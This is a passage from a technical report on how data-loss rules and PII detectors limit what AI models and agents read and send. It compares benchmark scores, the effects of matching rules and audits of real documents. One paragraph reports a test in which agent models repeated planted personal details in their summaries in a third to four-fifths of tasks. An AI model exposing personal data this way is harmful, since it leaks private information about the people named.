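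WindowsForum describes the files that the Cowork rule would exclude as "pre-classified", so Purview must have examined them beforehand. Microsoft is less clear about the Copilot rule. It says that Purview can detect sensitive data when Copilot retrieves a file, which might mean that Purview inspects the file at that moment. But in Microsoft's example, the recurring refresh finds card numbers in a years-old customer contract, which allows the rule to block the file. This suggests that the Copilot rule also looks up a stored result.

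The supply-contract example shows what such a rule would change. Suppose the company's policy names the label Confidential and bank account numbers, and the agent opens these four files:

| File | Purview's stored result | Current label rule | Planned rule for unlabelled files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract labelled Confidential | Confidential label | Blocks | Not needed |
| Unlabelled payment form with an account number, edited last week | Account number found | Allows | Blocks |
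| Unlabelled memo with the negotiated price, edited last week | Nothing found | Allows | Allows |
| Unlabelled 2012 contract with an account number, not opened since | None | Allows | Allows |

The memo and the old contract get through for different reasons. A better detector might recognise the memo, but it could not recognise the old contract until Purview scanned it.

This comparison of the size of the two effects uses the company with 100,000 files. It assumes that 3% of the company's 4,000 sensitive files have a correct label, as Cyera's figure would suggest, and that the detector's recall is 90%. The share of unlabelled files that Purview has already classified is unknown, so the 70% below is only an illustration.

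| Unlabelled files already classified | Detector's recall | Sensitive files that the rules block |
|---|---|---|
| None (label rule only) | Not applicable | 120 (3%) |
| 70% | 90% | 2,564 (64%) |
| 70% | 99% | 2,809 (70%) |
| 100% | 90% | 3,612 (90%) |

With 70% of the files classified, raising recall from 90% to 99% protects another 245 sensitive files, while scanning the remaining 30% with the original detector protects another 1,048. A company in this position would gain more from finishing the scan than from buying a more accurate detector.

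The planned rule would also cause false alarms, unlike a rule based on correct labels. If Purview has classified 70% of the harmless files and the detector wrongly flags 2% of those, the assistant would lose access to about 1,340 harmless files. Because the rule applies when the assistant reads a file, it would also prevent internal summaries that the company in the example permits.

Checks on the content that an agent is about to use or send depend less on earlier scans. Microsoft plans to preview two such checks in January 2027. One examines files that a user attaches or links to in a Copilot prompt. The other applies to agents on Windows computers, such as Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code. It can block a tool call, which is a request by the agent to use another program or service, if the call's text or files contain sensitive information. In Microsoft's example, the check stops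 a developer's agent from sending source code and access keys to an outside service.

Purview's existing check on email in transit has the same advantage. It can examine the summary the agent emails to the supplier even if Purview never classified the source files. But a search for account numbers will miss a summary that repeats a confidential price from the 2012 contract and leaves out the account number.

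### When the label is right but the rule fails

All the gaps so far are failures of detection or coverage, in which the system lacks a correct label or classification. In an enforcement failure, the system has the correct label but does not act on it. Willing's *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security* (2026) and TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* (2026) report one such failure. In January 2026, customers found that Copilot Chat was summarising emails labelled confidential in their Sent Items and Drafts folders, despite rules they had set up to prevent this. Microsoft confirmed the fault and began rolling out a fix in February.

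Measuring a detector's recall would not have revealed this fault, because the labels were already correct. An administrator can check for such faults by asking the assistant about a labelled item. Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes such a test, which used a confidential email about an invented "Project Bunny". The test took place after the fix had arrived, and Copilot replied that it had found the email but could not disclose the contents.

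## Benchmarks on text with known personal data

Asking Copilot about one labelled email shows whether a rule works, but not how often a detector is right. Measuring that requires text in which someone has already identified every sensitive value. Companies seldom have this for their own files, so researchers build benchmarks. Nearly all of these cover personally identifiable information (PII), which is data that identifies a person, alone or combined with other data. In the supply-contract example, they show how well a detector would find the name and phone number of the supplier's manager, but not whether it would flag the negotiated price as confidential.

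### How the tests work

A benchmark consists of texts and an answer key, which lists the position and type of every sensitive value. Some researchers use a program to insert invented names and numbers into ready-made sentences, or have a language model write a text around them. This takes little work and exposes nobody's data, but the text is artificial. Others have people mark the sensitive values in existing documents, which takes longer, and the annotators may miss some.

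The tester runs the detector on the texts and compares its findings with the answer key. Suppose a text contains "Please ring Dr Anna Lindqvist", the key lists "Anna Lindqvist" as a person, and the detector marks "Dr Anna Lindqvist". The score depends on the matching rule:

- Under exact matching, the detector has missed one person and raised one false alarm, because its finding starts a word too early.
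- Under partial matching, any overlap is enough, so the detector has found the person.
- Under word-by-word scoring, it has found both words of the name and wrongly flagged one other word.

A company that only wants to stop the email would count all three results as a success.

Most tests also require the detector to identify the right type of personal data. Detectors and benchmarks rarely use the same list of types, so the tester writes a table that translates one list into the other. A detector can lose credit for a correct finding if the table has a gap or a poor match.

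The scores for OpenAI's Privacy Filter vary with these choices. On PII-Masking-300k, a synthetic dataset from AI4Privacy, OpenAI reports an F1 score of 0.960 when it counts tokens and 0.926 when it counts whole values. The token score rose to 0.974 when OpenAI stopped counting false alarms that GPT-5.4 had traced to missing labels. This correction could only raise the score, because OpenAI did not look for values that both the filter and the labels had missed. Uppala tested the same model on 2,000 examples from the AI4Privacy data, required exact matches, and got 0.855. Part of the difference may be because OpenAI left out types of data that the filter does not cover and corrected some labels by rule before scoring.

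### Why Presidio scores 0.14, 0.20 and 0.76

Presidio is an open-source detector, originally from Microsoft, that combines pattern matchers with a word tagger from the spaCy software library. Researchers often use it as a baseline, and its F1 scores differ widely across three studies from 2026.

*PIIBench* (Jha, 2026) merged ten public datasets into 2.4 million short texts and tested eight detectors on 1,398 of them. Presidio scored highest, at 0.14. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write 13,427 records, such as emails, chats and log entries, in 25 languages. It tested five detectors on 1,000 of them, and Presidio scored lowest, at 0.20. *Mind the Gap* (Zafar and Nowaczyk, 2026) filled templates with invented personal details to produce 100 tidy texts and 560 messy ones, for example with typos, missing punctuation or mixed languages. Presidio scored 0.82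 on the tidy texts and 0.76 on the messy ones.

| Study | Text | Types scored | Match required | Presidio's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jha | Ten merged datasets in English | 48 | Exact position, same type | 0.14 |
| Vats and colleagues | Generated records in 25 languages | 51 | Any overlap, same type | 0.20 |
| Zafar and Nowaczyk | Messy template texts, mostly in English | Only types the detector supports | Any overlap, same type | 0.76 |

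The matching rule explains little of this gap. Vats and colleagues scored Presidio both ways and got 0.195 with partial matching and 0.145 with exact matching, which is close to Jha's result. The rule matters much more for some other detectors. On the same records, Privacy Filter scored 0.512 with partial matching, well ahead of GLiNER, an open model that searches for whatever types of data the user names. With exact matching, Privacy Filter fell to 0.171, behind GLiNER.

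The choice of data types has a larger effect. Zafar and Nowaczyk scored each detector only on the types it supports, while Jha counted everything in the merged answer key. Of the 3,383 values in Jha's test, 873 are figures from US companies' financial filings, such as revenue, and 459 are organisations, companies or miscellaneous names. Presidio found none of these 1,332 values, most of which a search for personal data should ignore. Without them, its recall would rise from 13% to 21%, still far below what Zafar and Nowaczyk measured.

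Some of the remaining gap probably comes from how Jha translated types and positions. The merged key puts names, age, height and eye colour under "person". It also has a separate "name" type, so a detector that correctly reports a name as a person may get no credit. Presidio scored 0.13 on email addresses and zero on IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices on a network). Jha attributes the zero to Presidio not covering IP addresses, but Zafar and Nowaczyk found that it caught every IP address and 95% of email addresses, even in messy text.

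Two specialised models also did surprisingly badly in their own fields. One of them, trained on the same dataset of financial filings that Jha included, had a recall of 2.1%, or about 72 correct findings, so it found at most 8% of the 873 financial values. Jha concludes that detectors fail outside the field they were trained on, but this does not explain why a model would fail within it. The 0.14 therefore reflects mismatched formats as much as Presidio's performance.

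Presidio's scores also depend on the text it is tested on. Only 40 of Vats and colleagues' 1,000 records are in English, and Presidio needs a suitable word tagger for each language to find names. Their records also contain many types of personal data that Presidio does not look for, such as trade-union membership. Zafar and Nowaczyk's templates mostly contain values in standard American formats, which suit Presidio's patterns. Uppala's scores for Presidio fall in between, from 0.27 on medical questions to 0.44 on a general synthetic dataset.

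A company can use the 0.76 as a rough guide to how well Presidio finds the types of data it looks for, and the 0.20 as a rough guide to how much it finds across a wide range of personal data and languages. Much of the difference between the scores comes from coverage, so a better card-number pattern would barely change the lower one.

### What each kind of detector misses

An overall score also doesn't show which values a detector misses. Vats and colleagues sorted the values in their answer key into three tiers of sensitivity. The high tier includes health, religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation, criminal offences and dates of birth. The medium tier includes names and account numbers, and the low tier includes cities and job titles.

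| Detector | Recall on high-tier values |
|---|---|
| Presidio | 7% |
| GLiNER | 42% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 57% |
| GPT-4.1 | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% |

Presidio did worst on the low-tier values, where a leak would do the most harm, and found only 23% of them. Its patterns suit values with a fixed form, which religions and diagnoses lack. Privacy Filter's 57% is less reassuring than it looks, because much of it came from broad labels for identifiers and accounts, and the filter had difficulty detecting religion.

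The two language models did better on the high tier than on the others. Vats and colleagues warn that this may be partly because generated text states such facts unusually clearly. For example, "Religion: Catholic" is easier to spot than a passing reference to someone's parish. The tiers are also uncertain. When people checked a sample of them, raw agreement was 90.5%, but agreement beyond chance was weak (a kappa of 0.25, where 1 is perfect).

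The detectors differ even more on incomplete values, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of a number. A reader may still be able to work out who or what these refer to. Presidio found 2% of them, GPT-4.1 found 78%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 84%.

Zafar and Nowaczyk compared Presidio with spaCy's word tagger on its own and with Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that a company can run on its own computers. All three missed more in messy text, but their precision hardly changed:

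| Detector | Precision, tidy text | Precision, messy text | Recall, tidy text | Recall, messy text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spaCy | 0.678 | 0.676 | 0.853 | 0.706 |
| Presidio | 0.755 | 0.744 | 0.893 | 0.780 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.925 | 0.920 | 0.917 | 0.787 |

A company that judges its detector by complaints may miss this pattern. Staff notice false alarms because their work stops, but nobody notices a missed value until it causes trouble. If employees start pasting chat messages into their files, recall could fall by more than ten percentage points while the share of flags that are false alarms stays the same.

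The detectors failed on different kinds of data. Presidio found every US social security number but missed email addresses written out like "eugenewalker at example dot com" and phone numbers with extensions. Its recall on card numbers fell from 90% to 70% when spacing was irregular. Qwen found every phone number but only 54% of card numbers in messy text, because it often labelled them as social security numbers. It also found only 78% of people's names, while spaCy found 95%.

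Some of these errors would not weaken a limit on an agent. Confusing card numbers with social security numbers makes no difference if the company blocks both. Qwen's recall on locations fell to 47%, but largely because it marked whole addresses without listing the city separately. An empty answer is more dangerous because it looks exactly like the result for a harmless file. Qwen returned an empty list for one very informal message that contained a name and an email address. For another 14 of the 560 messy texts, its output was too badly formed for a program to read, but a company can at least block the file in that case.

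### Combining detectors

Because the detectors fail on different values, Zafar and Nowaczyk recommend running several in parallel and merging their findings. They did not test this design, but Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026) tested a much larger combination in *The Text Beside the Image*. Their combination flags a word if any of its 13 detectors does. The detectors include Presidio, word taggers and language models.

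Maier and colleagues ran it on four collections of text. The first consists of German cardiology letters, to which they added invented names because earlier researchers had removed the real ones. The others are court judgments that people had annotated for privacy, news and other texts that linguists had annotated for language research, and emails from the energy company Enron.

| Collection | Recall on people's names | False-positive rate per token |
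|---|---|---|
| Cardiology letters | 99.98% | 13.1% |
| Court judgments | 99.6% | 15.0% |
| News and other texts | 93.5% | 6.8% |
| Enron emails | 99.1% | 37.7% |

The combination finds nearly every name in three of the four collections, but it also accumulates the detectors' false alarms, flagging more than a third of the harmless tokens in the Enron emails. A rule that stopped an agent at any flagged word would stop it at almost every email. When Maier and colleagues instead required two detectors to agree, recall on names in the emails fell to 83.1%.

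Even very high recall leaves names in a noticeable share of documents, because each document contains many names. The combination missed at least one name in 47 of the 1,268 court judgments (3.7%) and in 790 of the 5,994 news and other texts (13.2%). These misses matter most if the company lets an agent send documents after masking the personal details.

Finding more identifiers can take longer. Maier and colleagues also searched for the best group of up to three detectors. On the cardiology letters, the group with the highest recall found 99.2% of identifiers and took 58 seconds per letter. A faster group found 89.5% in 0.3 seconds. If an agent opened twelve files of that length and checked them one after another, it would wait over eleven minutes with the first group and under four seconds with the second.

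### Other languages and subjects

The news collection covers three languages, and the 13-detector combination did not work equally well in all of them:

| Language | Recall on all identifiers | Recall on people's names |
|---|---|---|
| English | 98.9% | 99.1% |
| Chinese | 86.8% | 93.2% |
| Arabic | 61.4% | 87.8% |

Identifiers other than people's names account for most of the gap. Average recall is 80.1%, but this depends heavily on the mix of languages. Arabic documents are only 7% of the total but contain 45% of the identifier tokens. A multinational company would need a separate recall figure for each language it uses.

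For Privacy Filter alone, the evidence on languages conflicts. On names in encyclopedic and news text, Uppala measured an F1 of 0.40 in English, 0.04 in Farsi and 0.03 in Ukrainian. OpenAI's own tests on synthetic personal data gave 0.88 in Arabic and 0.90 in Russian. Arabic and Farsi use nearly the same script, as do Russian and Ukrainian, so script alone cannot explain the near-zero scores. Another possible reason for the low scores is that OpenAI trained the filter to mark private people, while encyclopedias and newspapers mostly name public ones. That would lower scores in every language, but it does not explain why English is so far ahead on the same kind of text.

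The subject of a text matters even within English. Uppala ran Privacy Filter on 32 datasets without further training, and these are his results for the six English ones that contain personal data:

| Text | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General (AI4Privacy) | 0.862 | 0.849 | 0.855 |
| Customer support (Kiji) | 0.462 | 0.841 | 0.596 |
| General (Nemotron) | 0.464 | 0.704 | 0.559 |
| Finance (Gretel) | 0.638 | 0.490 | 0.554 |
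| Medical questions (SPY) | 0.324 | 0.818 | 0.464 |
| Legal questions (SPY) | 0.314 | 0.814 | 0.453 |

The filter's finance and medical scores are similar, but its errors would cause opposite problems. In the financial documents, it missed half of the values, including employers' names and descriptions of benefits. In the medical questions, it found most of the values, but two of every three flags were wrong according to the answer key. Uppala tells engineers to expect "false-positive rates" of 40–55% outside finance, by which he means the share of flags that are wrong. The share of harmless text that the filter flags would be much lower.

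Many of the flags scored as wrong in the medical and legal questions may not be mistakes. According to OpenAI, SPY's answer key includes only the details of the person asking the question, so if a patient names a doctor and the filter marks the name, it counts as a false alarm. After OpenAI trained the filter further on a tenth of SPY's training examples, its token-level F1 rose from 0.545 to 0.962. Precision improved the most, from 0.414 to 0.963, so the filter had probably learned to mark only the asker's details.

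A company could teach a detector its own rules in the same way. Uppala trained XLM-RoBERTa, an older and smaller model, on 500 labelled examples from AI4Privacy, and it scored 0.888, compared with 0.855 for Privacy Filter without extra training. The comparison somewhat favours XLM-RoBERTa, because Uppala accepted partial matches from it but required exact ones from Privacy Filter. On the medical questions, XLM-RoBERTa needed about 1,000 examples to match Privacy Filter, and more examples barely helped.

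### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

The benchmarks so far compare detectors at whatever thresholds the testers used. Suppose one detector finds 95% of card numbers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless texts, while another finds 85% and wrongly flags 0.1%. The first might simply have a lower threshold. To compare them fairly, a tester can adjust both until they wrongly flag the same share of harmless texts, then see which finds more card numbers. The tester can also set that share at a level a company would tolerate. Unlike precision, this share does not depend on how common sensitive texts are.

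In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, Hsu and Berlin (2026) used this method to test a detector they had built at Cisco. They took 100,000 real conversations from WildChat, a collection of chats that users had agreed to share for research. For each detector and each type of value, they chose the lowest threshold that wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of the conversations. They then measured recall on AI4Privacy and Nemotron at those thresholds.

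Their detector is a small model with 141 million parameters that looks for 12 types of identifier. Its training data came from 77 public datasets that had been labelled under different rules. To make the labels consistent, Hsu and Berlin wrote a detailed definition of each type and had GPT-5 Mini relabel all 1.12 million examples. They relabelled the two benchmarks in the same way. Under the new labels, their detector had the highest recall in 11 of 14 comparisons. For example, it found 97.6% of the card numbers in AI4Privacy, while NVIDIA's version of GLiNER found 68.5% and another version, GLiNER2, found 56.8%. Privacy Filter did better than the Cisco detector on phone numbers in the same dataset, with 94.8% against 90.4%.

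How far one detector leads another depends on the false-positive rate allowed. When Hsu and Berlin allowed a rate of 0.5%, GLiNER2's recall on card numbers rose to 81.5%, while their own detector, whose recall was already high, gained only one point.

The 0.1% rate applies to each type separately, so with 12 types the detector could wrongly flag up to 1.2% of harmless texts. In the company with 96,000 harmless files, that would be up to 1,152 false alarms. The real number could be higher or lower, because business files differ from chats and are often longer. Hsu and Berlin say that other kinds of text may need new thresholds.

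Even at a fixed rate, recall depends on which values count as personal data. When Hsu and Berlin scored the same outputs against the benchmarks' original labels, their detector's recall on social security numbers in AI4Privacy fell from 92.3% to 23.7%. The original labels include many numbers with no context to identify them. For instance, they mark a passport number in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!", although the sentence does not mention a passport. The new definition requires some evidence from the context, so GPT-5 Mini removed most of these labels.

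Hsu and Berlin used two other language models to judge a sample of the disputed labels in AI4Privacy. Their judgments matched the new labels in 68% and 72% of cases, so the new labels are not clearly right everywhere. A company might also prefer the stricter original labels, because if the code in the message really is a passport number, sending it exposes the customer whether or not the word "passport" appears.

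In Nemotron, the new labels mostly added values. IP addresses inside web addresses were originally labeled only as part of the web address, and the new labels also list them separately. NVIDIA's detector found 99.5% of IP addresses under the original labels and 72.1% under the new ones. NVIDIA had trained it on other examples from Nemotron, so it had probably learned to ignore IP addresses inside web addresses.

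### Newer models and sellers' claims

Several of these studies used language models that were no longer the newest by late 2026, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Ferrara, in *PrivacyBench V2.5*, tested more recent ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. His employer, Tonic.ai, sells software that replaces personal data with realistic substitutes. The benchmark simulates the workspaces of 21 fictional employees, with emails, Slack messages, PDFs and spreadsheets. In six of the workspaces, people marked 25,855 values in the messages, PDFs and Word documents. With partial matching, these were the results:

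| Detector | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tonic's pipeline | 94.3% | 90.9% | 92.5% |
| Presidio | 87.1% | 79.0% | 82.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 85.0% | 88.6% | 86.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.9% | 92.1% | 88.3% |
| GLiNER2 | 68.0% | 83.7% | 75.1% |

The two language models missed about 15% of the values, slightly more than Presidio, although Presidio raised more false alarms. Presidio's strong result fits the explanation above, since the test covers only ten types, most of them names, contact details and account identifiers. The language models also had a harder task because they had to write their own code to extract text from the raw files, so they may never have read some of the values they missed.

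Language models did much better on short pieces of text. *ScreenLeak* (Beaumont, 2026) tested detectors on 422 strings of the kind that appear on a computer screen, such as window titles. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each left nothing exposed in about 91% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 88%. Google Cloud's detector reached 38% and Presidio 35%, hardly better than the 34% from a few simple patterns. Window titles offer little context and contain items such as project names, which neither product was built to find.

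Beaumont also tested whether the same language models would withhold personal details while working as agents. He planted four details in what each agent saw on screen during a task, then asked it for a brief summary or next step. GPT-5.5 repeated at least one detail in 36% of the tasks, Claude in 64% and Gemini in 80%. These figures are rough because there were only 25 tasks, but they suggest that a company should not expect an agent to withhold personal data just because its model can recognise it.

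Sellers' own accuracy figures are hard to compare. Tonic comes first in its own benchmark, although it has published the data and scoring code so that others can check the result. Private AI, another seller, says that its detector missed much less than those of large cloud providers. *The Specialization Gap* (Thaine, 2025) bases this claim on about 45,000 words of text. Its average gives more weight to common types of data, so it could hide poor results on rare ones such as passport numbers. The two companies used different texts and compared their products with different rivals, so nobody can tell from their figures which product would miss less in a third company's files. A seller also has an incentive to choose texts and data types that suit its product, even if it scores them honestly.

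### What synthetic text cannot show

Benchmarks usually contain far more personal data than ordinary files do. In a Russian benchmark described in *GLiNER Guard* (2026), 79% of the examples contain personal data, while Hsu and Berlin found phone numbers in only 0.41% of real WildChat conversations. Detectors therefore have higher precision on benchmarks than on ordinary files. If 79% of the files in the 100,000-file example were sensitive, the detector's precision would be 99% instead of 65%.

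Synthetic texts are also less varied than a reader might expect from their number. The 560 messy texts of Zafar and Nowaczyk come from 56 templates, each filled in ten times with different values. A detector that makes an error because of one template's wording may repeat it in all ten texts. Their program also invented place names such as "Salaston", which the detectors almost never recognised, so recall on real towns could be higher.

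An answer key made from planted values can also be incomplete. The program that generated Tonic's workspaces listed the main characters' details in advance, but the finished messages also mention other people. Claude Opus 5 had a recall of 95.1% against this list across all 21 workspaces, and 84.9% against a fuller list that people compiled for six of them. The samples differ, but the names missing from the generated list probably account for some of the gap.

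A tool can also score higher on a benchmark if it was trained on similar text. NVIDIA's version of GLiNER learned from Nemotron's training examples. At the same threshold, it found 99.7% of card numbers in Nemotron's test texts but only 68.5% in AI4Privacy. Nemotron's test texts closely resemble its training texts, and a company's files are unlikely to resemble either dataset that closely.

Nobody has yet measured how well results on synthetic text predict results on real files. Vats and colleagues built tools to check whether detectors rank in the same order on both, but have not reported a result. The public collections of real documents cover too few languages, subjects and types of value. One of the main collections, the court judgments that Maier and colleagues also used, is entirely in English and shares only a few broad types with the Vats benchmark.

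## Audits of real documents and tables checked by hand

People who mark the sensitive items in real files by hand also learn how common sensitive data is, which harmless items resemble it and where it appears on a page, none of which they could learn from planted values. Researchers have published such audits of scanned business documents, data tables and source code.

### Scanned business pages

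RVL-CDIP is a public collection of 400,000 scanned pages, such as letters, invoices and resumes, that researchers use to test software for sorting documents. The pages became public through lawsuits against American tobacco companies. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026), nine annotators looked for eleven types of sensitive personal data in the collection and found at least one type on 15,956 pages, or 4.0%.

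This happens to match the prevalence in the 100,000-file example, but prevalence depends on the mix of documents. The collection has about 25,000 pages in each of 16 categories, and the resumes contain much of the personal data. In an earlier sample, 43.6% of resumes gave a date of birth. If that rate holds for all 25,000, resumes account for roughly 10,900 of the 12,800 dates of birth in the collection. A company that keeps few resumes could have a much lower prevalence.

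The annotations seem fairly reliable. Five annotators who judged the same pages from two smaller collections agreed closely on which were sensitive (kappa = 0.918). In RVL-CDIP, two people checked about half of the pages and one expert checked the rest, so they may have missed some sensitive values.

Larson and Leach had hoped to find the personal data automatically, so they tested four detectors on 1,773 of the annotated documents. For each type of data, the table shows the share of documents containing it in which each detector found it. The counts are for the whole collection.

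| Type of data | Values in the collection | Presidio | Google | Amazon | Microsoft Azure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security number | 2,342 | 97% | 93% | 77% | 70% |
| Age | 219 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Date of birth | 12,800 | Not supported | 82% | Not supported | Not supported |
| Sex or gender | 602 | Not supported | 100% | Not supported | Not supported |
| Seven other types | 18,812 | Not supported | Not supported | Not supported | Not supported |

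If each of the 2,342 Social Security numbers were on a separate page, Presidio would miss about 70 pages and Azure about 700. Which types of data the detectors support matters even more, because the seven types that none of them support make up 54% of the marked values. These include places of birth, marital status, citizenship, health and religion. Three of the detectors support only Social Security numbers and ages, which make up 7% of the marked values.

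### Text recognition and page layout

Larson and Leach first ran the page images through Amazon's text recognition service, Textract. Every detector received the same text, so the gap between 97% and 70% comes from the detectors. Text recognition errors probably caused misses in no more than about 3% of the documents, since Presidio found the number in the other 97% and could hardly have done so if Textract had misread it.

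A company with weaker text recognition could lose more accuracy. In a separate test, Larson and Leach changed the text recognition software, and the accuracy of models that sort documents into categories changed by 4.1 to 8.3 percentage points. Archivists at the Rockefeller Archive Center, who scanned digitised records for Social Security numbers in 2021, concluded that poor text recognition gives poor results with any detector.

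Even when the text is correct, a detector that relies on a nearby keyword such as "SSN" can miss a number because of how the page is laid out. On a form, the keyword may be in a column heading far above the number. In a biographical sketch, the number may appear in brackets after a name, with no keyword. Someone who tests a detector by planting numbers in ordinary sentences would be unlikely to include either case.

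The detectors' results may also differ because some are stricter about what counts as a Social Security number. The Rockefeller Archive Center tested detectors by planting about 60 made-up nine-digit numbers between a few words of text. Amazon's detector missed numbers without dashes unless a label such as "SSN" came before them, and it ignored numbers that the authorities had never issued. Presidio flagged almost anything with nine digits. The archivists chose Amazon's detector because it raised the fewest false alarms. These products have changed since 2021, but Presidio's higher recall on the scanned pages may still come with more false alarms.

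Larson and Leach did not measure precision, but it could easily be low because at most 0.6% of the pages contain a Social Security number. Even at 0.6%, a detector that found 97% of these pages and wrongly flagged 0.6% of the others would produce slightly more false alarms than correct detections.

### Home and business addresses

Home addresses are among the seven unsupported types, although some of the products detect addresses. The annotators marked home addresses as sensitive but not business addresses, and none of the detectors can tell the two apart. An address detector would probably find many home addresses, but it would also flag the business address in every letterhead. Telephone numbers cause the same problem.

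In the supply-contract example, the contract probably includes the supplier's own address and phone number. A rule against sending any address would stop the agent from sending the supplier its own published address. If the company turned off address detection to avoid this, it would also stop protecting employees' home addresses.

The annotators left out people's names for a similar reason. Names appear in signatures and distribution lists throughout the collection, and most of them are harmless. A name becomes a risk when it is beside a date of birth or a Social Security number, so the annotators marked the date or number instead. Many of the benchmarks in the previous section count every name, so their totals are hard to compare with this 4.0%.

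The pages date from roughly the 1950s to 2006 and concern a single industry. Employers then routinely used Social Security numbers to identify staff, so a modern company may have fewer of them on ordinary paperwork. It will also have more files that were never on paper and so don't need text recognition. The failures caused by distant labels and by business addresses are more likely to recur in modern documents, because today's forms and letterheads have the same features.

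### Detecting a type, then reconsidering it

The address problem also occurs in tables. A column of addresses may list shops or patients' homes, and sometimes only the other columns show which. Telkamp and Hulsebos (2025), in *Towards Contextual Sensitive Data Detection*, tested whether language models could use this context. Their test set has 66 anonymised tables with 2,061 columns from GitTables, a public collection. They labelled each column by hand with the type of personal data it contained, if any, and whether it was sensitive in that table.

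Their method, "detect-then-reflect", works as follows:

1. A language model receives the column's name and five of its values. It chooses one of 27 types of personal data, such as an email address, or "none".
2. If the type is not on the list of sensitive types, the column counts as harmless and the process ends.
3. Otherwise, a language model receives the headings of the whole table, five sample rows and the types found in other columns.
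4. The model rates the column as non-sensitive, moderately sensitive or highly sensitive. Either of the last two ratings flags it.

Suppose a table has an "address" column. The first step identifies the type as an address, whatever the table is about. The last step should rate the addresses as non-sensitive if the other columns contain company names and tax numbers, but flag them as sensitive if those columns contain employees' names and salaries.

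The last two steps of the general algorithm estimate the probability that the column is sensitive, given its type and the rest of the table, and compare that probability with a threshold. In the version that Telkamp and Hulsebos tested, the model instead assigns one of the three ratings.

The second look can only remove flags, so it can raise precision but never recall. The next table shows this effect, with error counts calculated from the reported precision and recall:

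| Detector | Precision | Recall | Missed, per 100 sensitive columns | False alarms, per 100 sensitive columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.53 | 0.63 | 37 | 56 |
| Presidio | 0.52 | 0.62 | 38 | 57 |
| Qwen3 14B, type only | 0.57 | 0.97 | 3 | 73 |
| Qwen3 14B, with second look | 0.73 | 0.94 | 6 | 35 |
| GPT-4o-mini, type only | 0.86 | 0.64 | 36 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini, with second look | 0.94 | 0.63 | 37 | 4 |
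| Trained Qwen3 8B, then GPT-4o-mini | 0.90 | 0.86 | 14 | 10 |

For Qwen3 14B, an open model that a company can run itself, the second look removed about half of the false alarms but made it miss three more of every 100 sensitive columns. GPT-4o-mini raised few false alarms but missed as much as Google did. In the last row, a smaller Qwen model trained by Telkamp and Hulsebos on 1,000 synthetic columns chose the types, and GPT-4o-mini took the second look. This pair had the highest F1 score, 0.88. Qwen3 14B with a second look would still suit a company that worries more about leaks than interruptions, because it misses fewer than half as many sensitive columns as the pair does.

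When Qwen3 14B judged columns from the whole table without first naming a type, its recall was 0.89 instead of 0.94, though its precision was slightly higher, at 0.76. The naming step seems to help by drawing the model's attention to columns it would otherwise miss.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Google's detector because Telkamp and Hulsebos accepted only findings that it rated "likely" or higher. Its looser default would probably have found more sensitive columns and raised more false alarms. Anonymised values may also put pattern-based detectors at a disadvantage, because a language model can still use the column headings.

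The language models were consistently weak on general identifiers, such as customer numbers. They usually recognised the type but rated it as non-sensitive. This error matters to a company whose customer numbers link directly to named accounts. The models also often rated names as sensitive where the annotators had not.

Reading only five values is another weakness. If one in 100 cells in a column of free-text notes contains an account number, five randomly chosen cells have only about a 5% chance of including one. The method suits columns where every cell has the same kind of content, so a company would need a different detector for the notes.

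### Time per column

The second look also takes time. Telkamp and Hulsebos measured the average time per column. The last column of the table below shows that time multiplied by 31, the average number of columns in their test tables.

| Detector | Seconds per column | Seconds for a 31-column table |
|---|---|---|
| Google, type only | 0.16 | 5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.46 | 14 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.20 | 37 |
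| Qwen3 14B | 1.62 | 50 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.89 | 90 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.94 | 91 |

An agent that opened one spreadsheet might reasonably wait 14 seconds, but an agent comparing ten spreadsheets would wait over eight minutes for Qwen3 14B to check them. Because the models read only five rows, a table with two million customers takes no longer to check than one with twenty. A company could therefore check its large databases in advance and leave only new tables for the agent to check during a run. GPT-4o-mini cost about $0.05 per table, or about $5,000 for 100,000 tables.

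### Using an organisation's own rules

Sometimes a table doesn't contain enough information to decide whether its data is sensitive. Hospital coordinates are harmless in most countries, but in a war zone they could help someone attack the hospitals. Telkamp and Hulsebos developed a second method, "retrieve-then-detect", for such cases and tested it with experts from the United Nations humanitarian office, OCHA.

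Humanitarian organisations in a country often agree on an information-sharing protocol, which lists the data they must protect. The program first uses GPT-4o-mini to extract the rules from these protocols. For each table, it looks up the rules for the relevant country, or a default set if the country has none. A language model then receives the rules, the table's headings and five sample rows. It gives each column one of four sensitivity levels and quotes the rule behind its decision. If any column is rated moderate or higher, the program classes the whole table as sensitive.

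In one case, the model judged a column that showed whether suppliers of relief goods came from Iran. It rated the column non-sensitive and cited a rule that allows sharing national or regional data about facilities. Two humanitarian data experts found such explanations accurate and useful for their own reviews. An office worker can also check such an explanation when an agent refuses to send a file.

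The test used 23 tables. Nine contained sensitive data, and the other 14 were real tables that looked risky but were harmless. The reported scores correspond to these numbers of errors:

| Model | False alarms without rules | False alarms with rules | Sensitive tables missed with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8 | 9 | 0 |
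| Gemma 2 9B | 15 | 12 | 0 |

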